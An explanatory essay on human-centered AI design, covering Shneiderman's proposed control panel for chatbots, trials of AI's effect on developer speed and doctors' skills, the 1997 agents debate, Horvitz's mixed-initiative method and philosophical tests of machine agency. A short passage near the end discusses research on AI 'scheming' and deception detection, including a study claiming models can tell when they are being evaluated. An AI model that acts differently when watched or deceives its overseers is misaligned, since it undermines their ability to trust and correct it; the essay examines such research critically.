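In March 2026, Shneiderman applied his approach to chatbots in a keynote at CHIIR, a conference in Seattle on how people search for and use information. Shah and White (2026), in *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*, record that he called generative AI "startlingly impressive, but alarmingly flawed" and asked for interfaces that give people more control over it. A week later, in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) described the interface he had proposed for ChatGPT.

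The user still begins by typing a request in ordinary language. Next to the request, a compact control panel shows some of the goals, styles, tones and formats she could choose. She can then refine the request by rewording it or by choosing from additional panels suited to her needs. The controls could include buttons, checkboxes, sliders and forms. Shneiderman models this design on the websites where people already book restaurants, flights and hotels.

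His main argument is that recognizing an option is easier than recalling it. He says that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but that most users don't know about them and so are unlikely to ask for them. Suppose someone types "explain how mortgages work" into an empty text box. She gets whatever the model produces by default. If a panel offered her a short summary, a worked example or a comparison table, she might realize that she needs a worked example with her own salary, which she hadn't thought to ask for.

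*The Keyhole Effect*, a February 2026 paper on data analysis, supports part of this argument. It claims that chat works well for stating what one wants and for summarizing results, but badly for the stages in between, such as exploring data, comparing alternatives side by side and examining details. This fits Shneiderman's design quite well, since he keeps the typed request and adds visual controls for refining it. An analyst comparing sales in twelve regions would probably rather look at twelve small charts than scroll back through twelve replies.

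Shneiderman says that his interface also removes the suggestion of a human-like agent, which supports users' confidence in their own abilities and makes clear that they are responsible for the results. He expects more people to take on ambitious tasks and experts to become "SuperExperts", but he doesn't report testing the panel with users.

The panel may not do everything he hopes. Goals, styles, tones and formats affect how a reply is written, but they don't determine whether it's true. A user could choose "formal", "for beginners" and "bullet points" and still get an answer that is false. Other controls in the same talk look more promising for accuracy. The abstract published by CHIIR (2026) recommends letting people set the scope of a search, as they can in Google's NotebookLM, which uses only their own documents, and in Google Scholar, which lets them choose a range of years. A user who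 knows that an answer draws only on six documents she selected can check it much more easily.

A second difficulty is deciding which options appear on a compact panel. If AI selects them to suit each user, it also influences what that user thinks to ask for, and the panel could change from one day to the next. Shneiderman warned in the 1990s that interfaces which adapt themselves in surprising ways make people anxious. A fixed panel would avoid this problem but would suit fewer requests. Shneiderman would probably answer that the text box is still there for anything the panel omits, which seems right, although people who rely on recognizing options are also the least likely to type something else.

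### Do developers work faster with AI?

Most of the better evidence on amplification comes from programmers, because they adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomized trial with 96 software engineers at Google. The engineers who had three AI features available spent about 21 per cent less time on a complex programming task, although the margin of error was wide. The researchers set the task, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI affects programmers' usual work.

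*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed to their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. They recorded their screens, reported how long each task took and submitted their code for the usual review.

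The researchers defined the effect of AI as the percentage change in expected task time when AI is used, so a negative number means that AI saves time. The developers predicted an effect of −24 per cent and afterwards estimated that it had been −20 per cent. The measured effect was +19 per cent, which means that AI had slowed them down. For a task that takes two hours without AI, the predicted time would be 91 minutes, the time estimated afterwards 96 minutes and the measured time 143 minutes. Economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent, both larger than the developers' prediction.

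The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The slowdown may also depend on the setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had strict quality standards, and only 44 per cent of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI editor in the study. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They caution that the result doesn't mean AI is useless elsewhere or that later models won't help in the same setting.

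The gap between the developers' beliefs and their recorded times is harder to dismiss. Shneiderman wants supertools to increase self-efficacy, people's confidence in what they can do. These developers finished the study believing that AI had helped them considerably. If they were wrong, feeling capable is poor evidence that a tool amplifies anyone's abilities, and designers who only ask users how they feel may be misled.

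METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, again with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

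METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks AI most likely speeds developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

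People's own estimates have kept rising. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave lower figures than any other group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. The self-reported doubling calls for caution, because people in that trial got even the direction of the effect wrong.

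Speed is also only one measure of what a person achieves. To make a product, people have to decide what to build, write the code, test it and persuade others to use it, so faster coding may just leave more work waiting at the next step. Activity can rise without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may produce longer code that does the same thing, or lead developers to split one piece of work into several.

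None of these studies directly tests Shneiderman's design advice, because they compare working with AI to working without it, while he compares two ways of building AI into a product. The tools in them also combined the two designs. In METR's first trial, developers who used Cursor could inspect each change, accept it or go back to an earlier version, which is close to what he recommends. But Cursor also had an agent that could edit files and run commands without constant input. In the second trial, some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. A proper test would give two groups the same language model with different interfaces, one built around a control panel and the other around an agent, and compare their results.

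### Extending an ability or outsourcing it

Shneiderman's book treats better performance as a sign that a tool has amplified its user. Andrada objects that being able to do more, or to do it more easily, doesn't always mean a person's abilities have been amplified. Sometimes the person has outsourced an ability to a computer and become less flexible as a result. So even if AI made every developer twice as fast, the developers' own abilities might not have grown. Andrada's example is satellite navigation, where there is growing evidence that the devices can harm people's ability to find their own way. A driver with a navigation app can reach more places than before, but if her phone battery dies in an unfamiliar town, she may be worse off than someone who never had the app.

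The objection suggests a second test. Productivity trials measure what people do with the device, but researchers have to take it away to find out whether people have lost an ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, using records from four clinics in Poland. The clinics had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel, and the doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

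Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A few months of regular AI use may have made even these experienced doctors less observant without it.

The result is a serious warning about skill loss, but the study was observational, and a single before-and-after comparison can't establish that AI caused it. The patients differed between the two periods, and researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. The clinics also carried out many more examinations in the second period, so tiredness could explain some of the fall.

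The best reply to Andrada begins with Engelbart, who credited abilities to the trained person and the equipment together. On his view, it's a mistake to assess people without their equipment. A photographer who lets the camera set the exposure can give more attention to composing the picture, and few people think less of her because she can't set it by hand. People have always given up some skills to get better at others. The important questions are whether the person and the device can do more together, and whether the person still directs the activity.

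This reply works well for cameras, where a failure ruins one photograph and the user can see it immediately. It's less convincing for the Polish clinics. A doctor sometimes has to work without AI, and even with it she may need to notice a growth that it failed to mark. Outsourcing a skill seems reasonable when the device is nearly always available and its mistakes are obvious or do little harm. If neither is true, the person needs to keep the skill, probably by practicing regularly without help.

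Andrada accepts part of Shneiderman's case. She thinks that having an ability involves regulating one's own actions, so she agrees that interfaces that increase human control are crucial for extending what people can do. But people can stay in control and still lose a skill. The doctors in Poland held the instrument and made the decisions throughout, and their detection rate without AI still fell. A driver who carefully chooses between three routes on a map is in control of her journey, but she may forget how to find her way just as quickly as one who takes the first route the app suggests. Shneiderman's 2020 paper lists the loss of skills that people may need when automation fails among the "difficult questions" that remain.

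Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington and one of the organizers of the Seattle conference, made a similar point in his correspondence with Shneiderman, who had written to him that any computing machine is just a tool, or a supertool. Shah replied that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know or reduce their motivation to learn, whereas current AI systems do both. He would like AI to work as a scaffold that supports people while they learn. A search tool of that kind might prompt a student to write her own explanation before it shows an answer, which would make it slower and quite possibly less popular. To find out whether such a tool can succeed, Shah suggested a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty text box.

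## Should software wait for instructions or act on a person's behalf?

Shneiderman and Maes debated this question twice in 1997, in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI 97, a human-computer interaction conference in Atlanta. Maes directed a research group on software agents at MIT and had founded Firefly, a company whose website recommended entertainment to its users. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates, in which the two agreed on more than the title suggests.

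### FilmFinder and Kasbah

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style of interface that was already succeeding. It had the continuous display and the quick, reversible actions that he now recommends for supertools. In his 1997 paper, he adds that users point, drag or press labeled buttons, so they don't have to learn a command language, and that they see the effect of each action at once.

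His main demonstration was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as colored dots. A dot's horizontal position showed the film's year, its height showed popularity in video stores, and its color showed the type of film. A user could drag a slider to remove films that were too long, press a button to keep only dramas, and zoom in on recent hits. The display updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking on one brought up a description and the cast. If the user set the maximum length too low and most of the dots vanished, dragging the slider back restored them.

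Shneiderman also showed a similar display of 4,700 young offenders for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice. It plotted each offender's age against the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The limit was 25 days, and many dots were far above it. Some dots also formed odd lines, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed young people from one county who had all come in on the same day on the same narcotics charge, after drug busts. Shneiderman argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person can see.

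Maes said that a software agent differs from ordinary software in four ways. It is personalized, because it has information about one user's habits and interests, and proactive, so it can take the initiative. It is also long-lived, running while the user does something else, and adaptive, tracking the user's interests as they change. One of her group's agents, Letizia, recorded which web pages a user read and looked ahead through the links on the current page. If the user often read about scuba diving, Letizia might point out that an entertainment site had pages about diving in Florida.

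Another of the group's projects, Kasbah, was a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. Someone selling a U2 album could tell her agent to ask for $12 at first, go no lower than $9, and sell within two months. She could also tell it to be tough and lower the price only near the end. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. Under those instructions, it would presumably refuse $10 in the first week but might accept it in the eighth. Maes's group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was setting up an experiment for 15,000 at MIT.

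Kasbah fits only part of Maes's definition. Its agents were long-lived and could bargain without prompting, but the seller supplied all the preferences, and nothing in Maes's description suggests that the agent learned the seller's tastes. The seller could have entered the two prices and the deadline with Shneiderman's sliders. She delegated the waiting and haggling. Kasbah therefore supports Maes's case for delegation better than her case for software that works out what people want.

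### The case for control and the case for delegation

Shneiderman's argument went roughly like this:

1. People should take responsibility for what they do with computers.
2. They can do so only if they are in control, which means that they understand the system and can predict what their actions will do.
3. Direct manipulation gives them that control, and software that acts on guesses about their intentions usually doesn't.
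4. Designers should therefore prefer direct manipulation.

Maes started from the user's workload:

1. People have more and more information and tasks to deal with, on a network that keeps changing and that nobody has organized.
2. Their time and attention are limited, and most of them have little training.
3. With direct manipulation, nothing happens until a person does something.
4. When the workload gets too high, a person has to delegate.
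5. Some tasks must therefore go to software that can act while the person is busy elsewhere.

Maes's fourth premise is too strong. An overloaded person can drop some tasks, and a better tool can increase how much they can handle, as FilmFinder did for someone choosing among 1,500 films. Maes had a better argument that didn't depend on overload, which is that a better interface doesn't help when someone doesn't want to do the task at all. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, because she didn't want to bother with cars.

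The weak point in Shneiderman's argument is the second premise, since people often answer for work they have delegated. A restaurant owner is responsible for the food even if she never enters the kitchen during service, but she can taste the soup and train or fire the cook. This suggests a more modest premise, that people can take responsibility for delegated work if they have some way to supervise it. Shneiderman complained that agent designs rarely let users monitor the agent, and that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic.

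Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents, and said she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general. But in her written statement for the March debate, published in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, she expected people to stop controlling, and taking responsibility for, every move the computer makes. The two statements are compatible if a person can be responsible for the result without being responsible for each step. A Kasbah seller, for example, would have to honor a sale at $9 even though she hadn't approved the offers that led to it.

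### Concessions and the closing exchange

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" about adaptive software. He still wanted the interface to be predictable, but he accepted that the algorithms beneath it could adapt. For example, when someone saves a file, the computer adjusts how it uses the disk in many ways, but she sees only that the file is there when she wants it. He expected collaborative filtering, which recommends things that people with similar tastes have liked, to become important in many fields.

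Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary. Users would still need a good interface, and they had to be able to bypass the agent. She avoided the terms "intelligent agents" and "autonomous agents" because she thought they caused even more problems than "agent" alone. She agreed that the most successful agents were almost invisible, with no cartoon character on the screen. She could imagine adding an agent to FilmFinder to learn which films someone looked at and highlight promising areas of the display.

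Shneiderman was delighted and said there was a "new Pattie." He quoted an older text by Maes about agents that would appear as living entities with animated faces. She replied that the passage came from her group's separate work on synthetic characters. She thought they disagreed partly because he designed for professionals with well-organized data, while she designed for untrained people on the Web. She had also chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Shneiderman warned that operators in cockpits and control rooms who can't predict an automatic system may switch it off in an emergency, even when it could help them.

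Near the end, someone in the audience suggested that any system that does something unexpected is already a step towards being an agent. Shneiderman answered that he favored more automation as long as it preserved users' sense of control and their responsibility, a word he said three times. He later developed the same position in a diagram of control and automation.

When asked what he disliked about agents, Shneiderman said that the idea limited designers' imagination and led them to neglect the interface. He also thought that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermined human responsibility, because it made the computer sound responsible for failures that programmers or operators cause. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* makes a similar complaint about saying that a system "decided" something. Above all, Shneiderman asked both camps to test their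 systems on real users doing real tasks.

Maes closed by saying that designers can't just keep adding sliders and buttons, so people would have to delegate some tasks. By then the disagreement was mostly about how much to delegate and what to call the software that did it.

### The autofocus camera

During the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to take pictures of them as they spoke, and almost all the pictures came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the center of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on the poster in the background.

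Shneiderman divided the responsibility among people. He took some himself because he hadn't given Wexelblat proper instructions. Wexelblat might bear some as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer would too, for a design that gave too little feedback.

As one would expect from Shneiderman, none of the blame went to the camera. But the story is also a little awkward for him. Wexelblat decided where to point the camera and when to press the button, but he couldn't see what it had focused on, so it still isn't obvious who was most at fault. Having control didn't help him much without feedback. Shneiderman's own moral was that agents don't always do what people expect and that using "agents (or auto-focus cameras)" takes some knowledge, which comes close to accepting Maes's point.

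### How the predictions turned out

Shneiderman was wrong about natural language. In 1997 he said that, as far as he could see, it had not been a success, and he named several defunct commercial programs for querying databases or running spreadsheets in ordinary English. Users in his lab's studies had also found information faster with displays such as FilmFinder than with natural-language queries. These observations were reasonable for the software of the time, but by 2026 Shah and White were describing AI as becoming the "de facto interface" between people and information. Shneiderman's own proposed interface for ChatGPT starts with a typed request, although he adds a control panel.

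His doubt that vague statements of a goal are usually effective is also less justified now. An AI agent can start work from "Get me to Vienna by noon", although the request doesn't specify whether the passenger minds changing planes in Frankfurt.

He was closer to the truth about speech. He expected it to suit disabled users and people whose hands or eyes were busy, but not to become a general tool, because he thought speaking uses some of the working memory people need for solving problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. Maes largely agreed, and added that speech systems often didn't understand her accent. Today's systems are far more accurate, and talking to a phone is normal, so he underestimated how far speech would spread. But most office workers still type and point, perhaps partly for the reason he gave.

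Shneiderman also predicted that humanlike interfaces were not the future of computing. Cartoon assistants mostly failed, but popular chatbots hold conversations and call themselves "I." Maes didn't foresee this either. She told the audience that most agents were not humanlike and didn't use natural language.

In her written statement, Maes predicted that direct manipulation would have to give way to delegation, and that agents would give almost anyone the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had. The first prediction looks wrong, since people now control their phones by tapping, dragging and swiping. The second looks more plausible than it did for many years. OpenClaw, the assistant that restarts its model every half hour and keeps notes about its user, fits Maes's four traits more closely than Kasbah did. At the 2026 CHIIR conference, Xin Luna Dong of Meta presented early work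 on an assistant that would, with permission, remember moments from its user's daily life. One of her systems infers people's interests from their casual photos.

The idea both of them endorsed has probably been the most successful. A streaming service, for example, shows rows of posters for people to browse and click, while an algorithm selects the posters. This is quite close to the version of FilmFinder that Maes imagined.

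### When to act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, responded to the debate by trying to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz tested the idea at Microsoft Research with LookOut, which worked with the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then wait, ask whether she wanted help, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to check.

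Horvitz chooses between these options by expected utility, scoring each outcome from 0 to 1. If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, then:

expected utility of acting = p × (utility if she wants it) + (1 − p) × (utility if she doesn't)

The formulas for asking and waiting have the same form. Suppose a colleague's message mentions lunch on Tuesday, and the utilities are as follows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

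| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

If LookOut creates an appointment the user doesn't want, the appointment covers the message she was reading. A question is a small interruption, whatever she answers. If LookOut waits when she does want an appointment, she has to open the calendar and type in the details herself.

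If p is 0.6, acting has an expected utility of (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.68. Waiting has (0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.64, and asking has 0.8, so LookOut should ask. With these numbers, asking is best whenever p is between one third and three quarters. LookOut should wait if p is below that range and act if it is above.

The thresholds depend on how good or bad each outcome would be. For the program that booked a flight via Frankfurt, let the right ticket count as 1 and a wrong, nonrefundable ticket as 0. Asking first is a minor nuisance by comparison, so it might count as 0.98. Buying without asking then has an expected utility of p, the probability that the ticket is right, so the program should do it only if p is above 0.98. Maes had kept to tasks where mistakes did little harm, and Horvitz's method extends her reasoning to tasks where they do more.

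LookOut also had features that made wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't identify a day, it opened the most relevant week and let the user do the rest. It waited before offering help, and waited longer after long messages, because people needed time to read them. Users could also start it by clicking an icon and set their own thresholds.

The method depends on good estimates. If a program calculates p as 0.99 but is right only 80 per cent of the time, it will often buy the wrong ticket. Designers can also easily leave something out of the utilities, such as the pleasure some people take in planning their own trips. They could allow for this by giving a correct action a utility below 1, but they would need to know which users feel this way.

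Horvitz's framework is still in use. In slides for an interaction design course, Professor Mutlu calls it "foundational" for proactive systems. A workshop at CHIIR in 2026 covered much the same problem, namely how proactive agents can anticipate what people need without eroding their trust.

### Is the software a teammate?

Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a courteous butler who makes suggestions and withdraws when his employer is busy. Technology companies now prefer words such as "copilot" and "teammate," which suggest a more equal relationship. In *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, McCarthy (2024) divides researchers into those who see AI as a tool, those who see it as a teammate, and those who avoid both words and study the "joint activity" of people and machines.

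Critics argue that calling AI a "teammate" is misleading and obscures human labor. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) argues that talk of collaboration takes credit away from the people whose labor goes into AI, including workers in the Global South. He points out that nobody describes a carpenter as collaborating with a hammer. In a December 2025 article on information seeking, Chirag Shah and Lynda Tamine write that the collaboration metaphor "fundamentally misrepresents these interactions" and obscures questions of agency, accountability and labor, a sentence that Shneiderman quoted to his mailing list.

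Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, gives three reasons why people and AI can't be partners in looking for information:

- People search because they are uncertain, and what they find changes their understanding. AI systems process patterns and have no uncertainty to resolve.
- People develop their understanding gradually, while AI produces separate, almost instant outputs.
- People have a stake in the answer. Someone who looks up a medical condition may be worried about her health, but nothing hangs on the answer for the machine.

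The second reason is already less convincing than the others, because some AI agents work for hours and store notes between sessions. Shah calls this continuity an engineering trick, but the user may not care how it works as long as the program can pick up where she left off. His third reason seems right about current products, but it's less clear that teammates must have the same stake in the outcome.

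Some defenders of "teammate" compare AI to working animals. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives presumably has no views on airport security, but it does a job its handler can't do, and the two depend on each other. McCarthy reports that defenders accuse their critics of confusing a teammate *of* humans with a *human* teammate. They also complain that the standard examples of tools, such as cameras and satellite navigation, are too simple to represent the complex work they have in mind.

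McCarthy finds the teammate metaphor compelling because people have so much experience working in teams. He adds that users will treat AI as a teammate whatever designers call it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that designers should encourage users to do so, and Shneiderman could reasonably reply that it gives designers more reason to discourage them.

*The Workflow as Medium* (2025) offers a more practical defense. It describes creative work with AI components in roles such as a hostile critic and a layout specialist, and claims that treating them as separate characters produced deeper criticism than thinking of them as tools would have. This "strategic anthropomorphism" doesn't require believing that the characters are real. But someone who regards AI purely as a tool can also type "list the five worst problems with this plan," and only a direct comparison would show whether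 the character adds anything.

McCarthy cites one measured success for people and AI working together. In a 2019 study by Duros and colleagues on identifying chemical compounds, chemists were right about 66 per cent of the time and the machine about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided how the machine gathered data, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent. The result supports combining the two, but it fits either description of AI, because the machine could equally be described as a very good tool that the chemists steered.

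The two sides also agree more about control than their vocabulary suggests. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) defends human-AI teams but insists that an AI teammate should not take control from a person. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) identifies scoping, signaling and repair as the mechanisms that make joint work possible. Roughly, the person and the system need to establish what the task covers, show each other what is going on, and fix misunderstandings. A designer could build all of this into a system and call it a supertool.

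The comparison with a human colleague is weakest when something goes wrong. Two analysts who send a client a false figure can both apologize, explain how it happened and lose the client's trust, but if one of them is a chatbot, the human analyst has to deal with the client alone.

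## Is being an agent a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Whether a chatbot can be a teammate depends partly on whether software can have goals. Shneiderman thinks only people have goals, so any computer is a tool. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is an agent if people can predict it well by treating it as one. Some computer scientists hope to test for agency by observing how a system behaves, or by changing its surroundings and checking whether it adapts.

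### Only people have intentions

Before the March 2026 conference in Seattle, Shneiderman wrote to Chirag Shah that humans have "agency, goals, intentions, desires, and abilities", and that no computing machine is more than a tool or a supertool. On his view, better software would not change this. He added that the word "agent" has made computers seem like people, which has led to many misconceptions.

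Shneiderman's answer is easy to apply, because nobody has to examine a program to find out whether it has goals. But his message states the view without arguing for it, and as worded it also excludes animals. A dog that scratches at the door seems to want to go out. If dogs can have goals, then having goals doesn't require being human, and Shneiderman needs to identify some other property that people and dogs have and software lacks.

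One candidate for what makes a system an agent is having goals that nobody else supplied. In *We the Doomers*, a teaching post from Western University, an engineering professor explains that programmers adopted "agents" as an abstraction so that they could specify a broad goal and let the software find the steps, rather than write out every instruction. The professor once worked at IBM with agents that chose which warehouse aisle a bulk order should come from. The goal always came from outside, typically from a product manager. But a warehouse worker also gets her orders from a manager, and she is certainly an agent. Shneiderman could reply that she has other goals, such as getting home by six, while the software has only the one it was given.

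Another candidate is being alive, or something close to it. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, follow norms of its own, and do more than react. ChatGPT fails this standard because it doesn't maintain itself, its norms come from the scores developers use in training, and it is fundamentally reactive. A dog that never finds food will die, so success matters to it in a way it doesn't to ChatGPT.

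This supports Shneiderman's conclusion about computers better than his own wording does. It is also so demanding that a program could pursue a target competently for weeks and still not count as an agent, which gives little help to someone trying to predict what the program will do next.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett started from how people predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. People take a third stance, the design stance, when they expect an alarm clock to ring because its makers built it to.

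Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Physics explains a falling stone better than saying it "wants" to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network that picks its moves would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

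For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, and there is no further question of whether it *really* has beliefs. Many people dislike this view because it seems to make agency depend on who is watching. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List proposes a more realist version, in which the success of the stance is evidence of agency but doesn't constitute it. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

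A critic may say that software only behaves *as if* it had goals, since underneath it is just an algorithm. In reply, List argues that a correct low-level description doesn't make a high-level one false. A voter is made of cells and electrical signals, yet political scientists explain her vote by her preferences. This is a good reply, because an argument like the critic's would also rule out human agency. But it doesn't show that any particular program has goals. For that, explaining the program's behavior by goals has to work better than the alternatives.

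A related objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which merely produces text that statistically fits its input. In response, List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that training could produce states resembling beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps a model predict text. He also cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is some evidence for something like beliefs, but the evidence for desires is weaker, since a model could represent the geography of Europe accurately without having any goals.

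The intentional stance is harder to use on language models than on animals because the models' goals are less certain, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume for a language model. Conversation also blurs the difference between speaking and acting. If a woman says she left her keycard at home and then goes home to fetch it, her action confirms that she believed what she said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement to take as its belief.

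Researchers sometimes ignore these difficulties. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares studies of "scheming" by AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and argues that the findings often don't justify the mental vocabulary researchers use to describe them. In one study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models "can identify when they are being evaluated". But sorting transcripts on request is a different ability from noticing, unprompted, that one is being tested.

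### Testing behavior with Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's contrast into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that its actions serve. An observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions, watches the system, and updates the odds with Bayes' rule, which favors whichever description makes the observed behavior more likely.

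Suppose a small robot comes to five junctions, and at each one it takes the turn that leads to its charging station. Assume that an agent heading for the station would do this with probability 0.9 at each junction, since it might make mistakes, and that a device which ignores the station would do it with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the five turns as independent:

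- Probability of all five turns if the robot is an agent: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590
- Probability of all five turns if it is a device: 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031
- Probability that it is an agent: 0.590 ÷ (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95

If the robot takes a wrong turn at a sixth junction, the probability falls to about 79 per cent. The result also depends on the starting odds. An observer who initially gave "agent" a 1 per cent chance would put it at about 16 per cent after the five correct turns.

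In their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues used a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent hypothesis covered systems that were trying to reach one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device hypothesis covered systems that reacted only to their last move and the square in front of them, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. They got these results:

- A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was almost certainly an agent, with odds of roughly 940 to 1.
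- One that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device.
- One that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still came out as an agent, because a simple device was unlikely to get there.
- One that headed for the magenta balloon and then went to the green one came out as an agent only if the calculation allowed for a change of goal.
- One that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92 per cent probability of being a device.

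The last result shows a limit of the method. Neither hypothesis predicted the random moves well, but the calculation has to divide all the probability between them, so 92 per cent only means that "device" was the less bad of the two.

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. They measure how much sense it makes to call something an agent, which is closer to Dennett's view than to detecting hidden goals.

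### Testing whether a system adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly, as though it were trying to stop the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. The paper uses this example to criticize the Bayesian approach, which considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent.

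Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

An experimenter can now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. Or the experimenter can leave the cheese where it was and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that is after the cheese should then choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that merely has a habit of turning right would keep choosing right in both tests.

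The method can also distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice. That would show it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its creation process* as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reward. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is frozen and in general isn't an agent.

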